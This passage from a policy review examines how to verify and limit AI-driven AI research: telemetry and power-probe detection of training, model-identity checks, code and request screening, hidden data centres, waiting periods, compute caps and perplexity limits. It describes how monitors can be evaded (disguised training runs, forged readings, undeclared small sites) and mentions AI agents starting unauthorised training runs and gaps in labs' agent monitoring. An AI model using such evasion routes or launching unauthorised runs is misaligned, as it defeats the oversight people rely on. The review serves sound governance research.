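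Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings that chips already produce can reveal AI training. They recorded nine such readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. The data covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and other jobs such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

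They then spent five rounds disguising training as something else and teaching the classifier to recognise the disguises. Its accuracy on types of disguise it had not seen averaged 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent including disguises by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The worst result was 43 per cent. Training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better, because the traffic between the chips provides more clues. This is encouraging because a large training run needs many chips, but the largest set-up tested had only eight. The same researchers also designed both the disguises and the classifier, and a strongly motivated state might invent better disguises.

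The readings also pass through software that the chip's owner controls, and an owner who can forge them can defeat any classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume hardware that protects the readings, signs them and proves that the monitoring software is genuine. That hardware is harder to build than the classifier.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, so they did not have to rely on the owner's software. From 930 five-second recordings, their detector sorted jobs into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Training can be identified because the weight update briefly lowers the chip's power use.

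Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each on a detector that had not been exposed to it. The detector caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one.

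Disguising a training run also slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in these tests, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and about 326. Even an imperfect detector could therefore delay a motivated actor somewhat by forcing them to use a disguise. However, someone has to install probes inside the data centre and make sure nobody tampers with them.

Neither prototype can identify whether a workload is AI research. An AI agent that proposes ideas, writes code and interprets results is running inference. A data centre could run thousands of these agents without doing any training, and its power use might look much like that of a busy chatbot service. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to distinguish because it alternates between generating answers and updating weights.

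### Proving which model a chip runs

An inspector who knew which model was running could at least tell a customer-service model from one that can do research. In the usual proposal, the operator records each request, the answer, and the random numbers used to produce it. The inspector picks a sample, recomputes the answers with the approved model on trusted machines, and compares the results. If 1 per cent of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

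Honest operators can fail this test because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small errors build up. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. In the tests that *EigenAI* (2026) reports, repeated runs always matched on the same type of chip and never matched between an A100 and an H100.

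*DiFR* (2025) predicts that inspectors will need statistical tests that tolerate such differences, because real services mix several kinds of chips and software. But any tolerance leaves operators some room to cheat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents software that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so that an inspector could demand an exact match without owning the same hardware or slowing the operator's service. The operator would have to disclose enough about its set-up for the inspector to reproduce it, and avoid certain operations whose order is unpredictable.

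Re-running declared work can't reveal work that the operator left out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore combines it with compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do and shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. The accounts have to be very accurate. If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of the time on 10,000 H100s, that would equal 500 chips running continuously. In a year, at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's training run. They could also run about 60 copies of an AI researcher that needs eight chips.

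Scher and Thiergart also see promise in slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that is only fast enough for text. This would obstruct large training runs without requiring anyone to read the operator's code, though improvements in distributed training would make the restriction less effective. The restriction would hardly affect automated researchers, which can collaborate by exchanging text.

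Proof of a model's identity is useful only if someone knows which models to allow. Nobody can yet prove that a model can't do AI research, since further training or better software may bring out abilities that testers missed. Scher thinks this favours a list of approved models over a list of banned ones. Every new model would then be illegal to run until someone approved it, which would heavily burden ordinary developers.

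### Reading code and requests

Scher proposes that an AI system read all the research and production code of companies that declare themselves to inspectors, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents. The system would report only findings relevant to the rules, such as a new training algorithm in a file, and people would look only at the flagged cases. Many programmers already use AI tools to review code for bugs, but no published test appears to show how well such tools recognise prohibited AI research. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model.

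In a related check, reviewers would compare the code of each training job on large monitored clusters with a record of known methods. They could then notice a new method that a covert project had invented on a few hidden chips and wanted to use on a big cluster. The check looks worthwhile because Gundlach's experiments suggested that some of the most valuable ideas help mainly at scale. It fails if the project has a big enough cluster of its own.

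Providers of hosted models already run classifiers on requests and answers to detect prohibited uses. Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers every request would be much harder. Accurate classification would also be difficult, because a student tuning a small model and an engineer on a covert project may ask for help with the same bug. The provider would have to judge the purpose and scale of the work from fragments of it.

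Companies also need to monitor their own AI agents. Before agents do most of the research, Clymer and colleagues want developers to have tools that detect agents starting unauthorised training runs. METR (2026) and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) report that outside testers found gaps in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

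### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people doing prohibited research. If its classifier flags 99 per cent of the violators and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 99 violators and about 10,000 innocent customers. Closing every flagged account would punish about 100 innocent customers for each violator.

If a second review of the 10,100 flagged accounts keeps 95 per cent of the violators and clears 99 per cent of the innocent customers, about 94 violators and 100 innocent customers remain, and investigators can look into those 194 accounts one at a time. People could do the second review by hand. At half an hour per account, it would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. If the provider screened every account monthly and got a similar number of alarms each time, it would need about 36 people,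 which a large company can afford.

The second review helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Many of the innocent customers are machine-learning engineers whose requests resemble prohibited research, and a second classifier reading the same text may well flag them too. If it clears only 80 per cent of the innocent customers, 2,000 of them remain alongside the 94 violators. Reviewers would do better with new information, such as the customer's employer and available compute, but collecting it means asking thousands of innocent people about their work.

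False alarms are also a problem for chip monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3 per cent of jobs that are not training. If 100 of a data centre's 100,000 chips were secretly training, one check would correctly flag 99 chips and wrongly flag around 3,060. Because a serious training run lasts for weeks, an inspector can repeat the check to remove random errors, but a legitimate job with an unusual power pattern could be wrongly flagged every time.

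### People who might talk

The people who work on a project usually know its purpose, which can't be determined from power readings. Auditors inside a company can ask them directly, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are an early version of this. Auditors can't visit a site they don't know about, so Scher ranks whistleblowers first for detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, anonymous reporting channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

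A project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is over 99 per cent with 500 people, 18 per cent with 20 and 5 per cent with five. The 1 per cent is illustrative, and a state that selects loyal staff and threatens their families could push it far lower. Automation weakens this measure because a project that replaces 480 of its 500 researchers with AI agents loses most of the people who might have exposed it.

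Developers could try to make AI agents refuse to help with dangerous model development. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to follow agreed principles, including refusing to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also do little to stop someone who had the weights and could train the refusals away.

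Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, interview people close to a suspected project, and look for chip rentals, payments and recruitment. Scher considers AI research harder to find than the weapons programmes these agencies are used to looking for, because chips and data centres are its only physically noticeable inputs, and the research needs relatively few of them. Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

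### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining methods so that one catches what another misses. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and describe six layers:

- security features in AI chips that keep a record of what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
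- sensors that measure power and other physical signals, combined with partial re-running of the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much assurance. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. Record-keeping features inside chips could reveal the most, but a government would have to trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. Some sensors and interception devices could be added to existing chips.

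Inspectors can sometimes do the work of technology that isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, without waiting for chips that securely report their own location. The obstacle then becomes political, because governments must let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

If each of the six layers missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it once in 64 cases. In practice, one decision by the violator can defeat several layers together. A hidden data centre has no inspectors' devices in it, so unless its chips report on themselves, it escapes all three technical layers, and the chance of missing it rises to one in eight. If its small staff is also completely loyal, only intelligence work could still detect it.

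### Data centres that nobody declared

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU*, which examines how well each type of measure would work as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect tracking new chips and monitoring known sites to keep working fairly well, because inspectors can follow each chip individually, but they expect hidden sites to become rapidly harder to find.

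A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that is conspicuously large for the building. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table also shows what a site of each size could do if it used all its chips either to run AI researchers, at eight chips per copy, or for training at 40 per cent utilisation.

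| H100-equivalents | Appearance from outside | AI researchers it could run | Training compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 12 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | A commercial building with ordinary chillers | 125 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 1,250 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip detection limit applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. It rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Where owners do try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

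Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small clusters. A 10-megawatt site stands out because, by one estimate, only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are that large. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses, so an inspector using these records to look for a 100-chip cluster would again face many false alarms.

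Researchers without access to secret information have found only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then filling in the details from permits and company disclosures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites found this way held 15 per cent of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although the search targeted only large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A site just under that size could hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

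Searching ownership records works better, tracing 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those are presumably doing ordinary work, but the difference between the two searches supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to follow chips through the supply chain rather than rely on spotting buildings.

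*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but the connections between chips need constant repair by hand. During one Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could do this underwater, and an underground site or a disguised factory would be easier. A hidden site that only ran AI systems doing research would have less trouble with repairs, because each copy uses a few chips and the other copies can keep running when one fails.

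Automation reduces the number of possible informants. It also makes hidden sites harder to find, because a project can do much of its work through inference, which suits small, scattered sites better than training does. Scher mentions that automation also gives inspectors an advantage, because intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. That helps at a declared company, where inspectors can read an agent's complete working record, but not at a site they can't find.

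### Privacy, secrets and power

The least intrusive methods also reveal the least about research. Power readings contain no customer conversations, but an inspector can't use them to determine what an inference job is for. Request screening can reveal the purpose because it examines what people write to a model, including medical worries, business plans and political opinions. Automated screening that passes on only suspected violations exposes less, though customers it wrongly flags still lose their privacy.

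Companies and states would also worry about theft. To re-run a sample of work, inspectors need the model and its inputs, which may be worth billions to a competitor. Scher and Thiergart want the re-runs to take place in data centres that every party trusts, and admit that this would be hard to achieve. Code review has similar risks, and a single system with access to every leading developer's methods would be an obvious target for spies.

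A government could also turn these tools against its opponents, for example by consulting a register of AI researchers to decide who may travel. Hardware that lets an authority switch off chips remotely is particularly dangerous if misused. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action, and limiting monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

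That last safeguard would protect universities and small businesses, but it would also exempt research on eight chips, which by Barnett's count was enough for many past innovations. At the other extreme, a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote would require monitoring of clusters above about 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Such clusters are roughly 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would have to rely on owners to declare them, many of them universities and ordinary companies.

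## First attempts to limit the use of AI in AI research

Rules on using AI in AI research are very new. One company adopted a short waiting period in November 2026. Nearly everything stricter is still a proposal, a bill or a draft treaty. There are no data yet on the effects of any of these limits, so the case for them rests on arithmetic, simulations and argument.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

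The mildest limits are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies say which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI then has to tighten its security. A model reaches the upper level if it can fully automate AI research, or if it delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. A fourfold acceleration alone would therefore not trigger the halt. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 mainly recommends better protection of model weights in response to faster AI research.

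Anthropic's threshold is lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by late November the company had said it met this threshold. Anthropic still uses its newest models for research, after a short wait.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favours a rule with a more definite consequence, which requires resources to shift once a threshold is passed. Such a rule requires no shift if automation stalls, so sceptics should find it easier to accept. Tying the rule to a measurement also makes sense because, as an essay in Noahpinion concedes, present data don't show when AI research will be fully automated. But a company close to the threshold has a reason to measure leniently.

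### Anthropic's two-week wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants AI development to slow down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

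Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety and security teams can use the new model immediately. Capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model, so how much they lose by waiting depends on how much better the new one is.

Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.4 times as fast as people working without AI. In 14 days, researchers with the old model get through 28 days' worth of unaided work. With the new one they would have got through 33.6. They need about 2.3 days at the new speed to make up the missing 5.6. In general,

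delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed-up ÷ new speed-up)

If the new model gives a speed-up of 4 and the wait is 90 days, the delay is 45 days. The rule therefore causes a short delay when models improve in small steps and a much longer one after a big jump, when extra time for testing is most valuable.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and Constantin reports that over 100 more staff are moving to safety and security work. These steps suggest real effort, but nobody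 has shown how much they reduce the risk of stolen weights or of losing control of a model.

### Sixty to ninety days by law

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait. His essay proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During the wait, the rule would forbid using frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones to improve future frontier models.

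Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, considers 14 days far too short and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that model by at most 84 days, and only if research stood still during each wait. By the formula above, the total delay would be only 14 days if each generation improved research speed by a fifth, or 42 days if each doubled it.

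Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. This delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs, but it is limited because research continues throughout with a model that is only slightly behind.

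In the simple model of the feedback loop, growth becomes infinite in finite time because each software improvement immediately enlarges the AI workforce. If every improvement had to wait 60 days before adding to that workforce, the workforce during any 60-day period would depend on software that existed when the period began, so progress could become extremely fast but not infinite. Ord suggested a minimum interval between generations for the same reason. A waiting period has the same effect but lets developers train the next model in the meantime.

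The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer lag, with companies allowed to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would usually get new models before the developer could use them for research, so the public would see what the models could do. Customers could also do AI research with them while the developer waited.

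### California's bill

On 7 December, a California senator introduced SB 27, the first bill to combine a waiting period with a cap on research compute. It would apply from April 2027 to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank.

SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this exemption as the bill's worst weakness. If algorithms become 3 to 60 times more efficient each year, a new model just below the threshold would match one trained six months earlier with 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could do its research with the small new model and be barely affected by the bill's six-month wait. It could also let a start-up do the research, since the bill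 doesn't stop a small company from using a frontier model immediately. Lifland and colleagues still support the bill, and have advised one of its sponsors.

Independent checks on how developers divide their compute would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. A federal law might also override the bill before then. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan draft in Congress would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

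### Caps on research compute

A compute cap limits the share of its chips that a company can use to make models more capable, leaving the rest for serving customers or safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that auditors verify the figures, and that companies then shift chips out of capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

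In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15 per cent cap would cut that research to just under a quarter of its former compute. But if the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, capabilities research would be back to its former amount after about 19 months, even with the cap in place. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage.

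The table compares the estimates for waits, a delayed training run and a cap.

| Limit | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
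| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, because postponing one training run achieves little if other research continues, while a cap slows experiments and AI labour from its first day.

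In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows progress immediately, whereas a lag has most of its effect later, when new models are speeding up research a great deal. Leicht (2026) is less optimistic in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks companies could game limits on inputs fairly easily, and that practical constraints make most ways of slowing AI development almost unworkable today.

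### Limits on how capable models may become

OpenAI has proposed limiting the models themselves. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The proposed measure, called perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

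The pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

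This measure has an advantage over a FLOP threshold, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a developer gets a better base model from the same chips, the loss falls and the model comes closer to the limit. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but not the use of loss as the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out his evidence in Chinese, including comparisons of two pairs of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but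 scores 137 against o3's 149, so a cap based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A cap on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Developers would need a common test, since OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code.

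Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same ratio held for closed models under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. The slowdown could easily be smaller, because capped developers would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning than the developers in Ivanov's data did.

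A government could limit risk directly instead of limiting capability as a proxy for it. In the most ambitious option from the AI Futures Project, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and keep it below, for example, 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach about 40 per cent after 17 months. The group admits that this is enormously high and that even 1 per cent might be very hard to achieve. Nobody knows how to measure this risk to within a few percentage points, so the rule would depend heavily on who the assessors were.

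### Refusals, moratoriums and a treaty

Developers could train their models to refuse AI research. Unlike a wait inside the company, this would restrict customers, and it would close the gap that SB 27 leaves for start-ups. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did the research requested in the post-training tests described earlier, so neither refuses such work by default. Refusals would also block students and ordinary engineers, and people with the weights could still remove the refusals with further training. Nobody appears to have tested how many motivated actors they would stop.

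KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China.

The draft treaty that Scher co-wrote in November 2025 goes furthest. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise let people build dangerous models below the cap.

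A hidden cluster of 100 H100s, far too small for satellites to detect, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine and a half months. The treaty is the only proposal here meant to cover every kind of actor, and it also needs the most intrusive checks.

### Does slower research reduce risk?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. That works only if a limit provides enough time and people use it well. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but they estimate that his 60-day wait would add four months. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. No experiment can settle how much time is enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make a far more capable system safe.

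How developers use the time may matter more than how much they get. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits the loss to customers and the delay to each new capability. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent under a more optimistic assumption. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point.

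Gan's model provides little evidence about a moratorium, because its starting probabilities are assumptions and its regulator can't impose a long delay. Its results do suggest that a short wait achieves little unless more safety work happens during it. An advantage of Anthropic's wait here is that the company's safety staff can use its best model for two weeks before its capabilities staff can.

Limits on leading developers don't bind a covert project or a group with downloaded weights, but they may slow both indirectly. If American companies had weaker models and less advanced methods, rivals would have less to steal or distil. The AI Futures Project counts this as one of the main benefits of American limits. The delay would depend on how much an actor relies on copying, which is uncertain even for the Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of it.

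### Will rivals slow down too?

Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He says that when recruits tell other companies which practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner.

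No rival appears to have adopted Anthropic's wait. Altman and Brockman did write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. But Constantin notes that, the day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest model's gains.

A rival could match a wait that causes a 2.3-day delay without losing much. A 45-day delay is harder to accept when, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This may be why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. Within the United States, a law requiring every developer to wait would remove the risk of falling behind rivals that don't.

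A delay could also reduce the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China copied nothing and kept its present pace, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up between 29 and 83 per cent of that lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that compute increasingly supplies research labour. On this view, the United States could slow down, then speed up again if China came too close. The argument is weaker if China pools its chips in one project or if export controls fail, both of which Parrack discusses. It seems strong enough to justify a wait of a few months, but not a pause of many years without China's agreement.

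Antitrust law is a further obstacle. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like one. Neither a company's decision to wait alone nor a statute that applies to everyone requires such an agreement. OpenAI's common limits carry more antitrust risk than either. Pachocki suggests that each company adopt the limits individually, but they work only if the companies choose similar ones, so the developers would probably want the authorities to approve the arrangement first.

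### Separating safety from capabilities research

Many use limits exempt safety research, but much of that research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety work and made chatbots useful enough to sell. Anthropic's automated researchers studied how to supervise a strong model with a weak one, but a method that gets good performance from poor training signals would also have commercial value. Under Anthropic's wait, the company's own staff have to decide whether each project counts as safety research.

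The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research will be a mixture. It proposes requiring a company to devote, for example, 25 per cent of its compute to safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. The company could still use that compute to pursue capabilities, but its competitors would benefit too, and auditors would only need to check that it had published. However, companies would keep their best methods out of the experiments, so the safety research might not apply to their real models. Publishing capability gains would also help motivated actors not covered by the rule. The group suggests starting at 5 per cent, which is low enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities.

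The definition of a new model matters just as much. Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei's proposed law would apply to one with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could get around both by releasing a series of small improvements, none significant by itself. SB 27 prevents this by counting the wait from the last change to a model's weights. A change to the weights is much easier to check than a significant improvement, but even a trivial fix would restart the wait.

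These problems are less serious for blunter rules. An auditor can count the chips that serve outside customers without judging anyone's research. A total ban on AI assistance would need no exemption for safety research, though it would take away the tools that safety researchers may need most.

### Lost benefits and self-interest

Slowing AI research also delays any benefits from the next models. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean many preventable deaths. Limits on using AI in AI research do less of this harm than limits on customers, because doctors and scientists can go on using existing models. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute out of capabilities research raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. A two-week wait does the public almost no harm,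 but a long moratorium would have to prevent a substantial risk to be justified.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the wait. Strict rules can protect established companies from newcomers, though SB 27 would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *RTFB* that such bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

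The companies' interests don't justify rejecting a limit, but they are a good reason not to let the companies administer it. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, which projects count as safety research and whether to lengthen its 14-day wait. Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier. Kaplan mentions evaluators inside the companies, and METR's staff at Anthropic could presumably check from the company's logs whether it observes the wait.

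## Historical precedents for restricting technology and research

Limits on using AI in AI research are too new to have results, but governments have tried to restrict other dangerous technologies since the 1940s, and historians know how several of those attempts turned out. The comparisons are rough because none of those technologies could do research to improve itself.

### Nuclear exports and inspections

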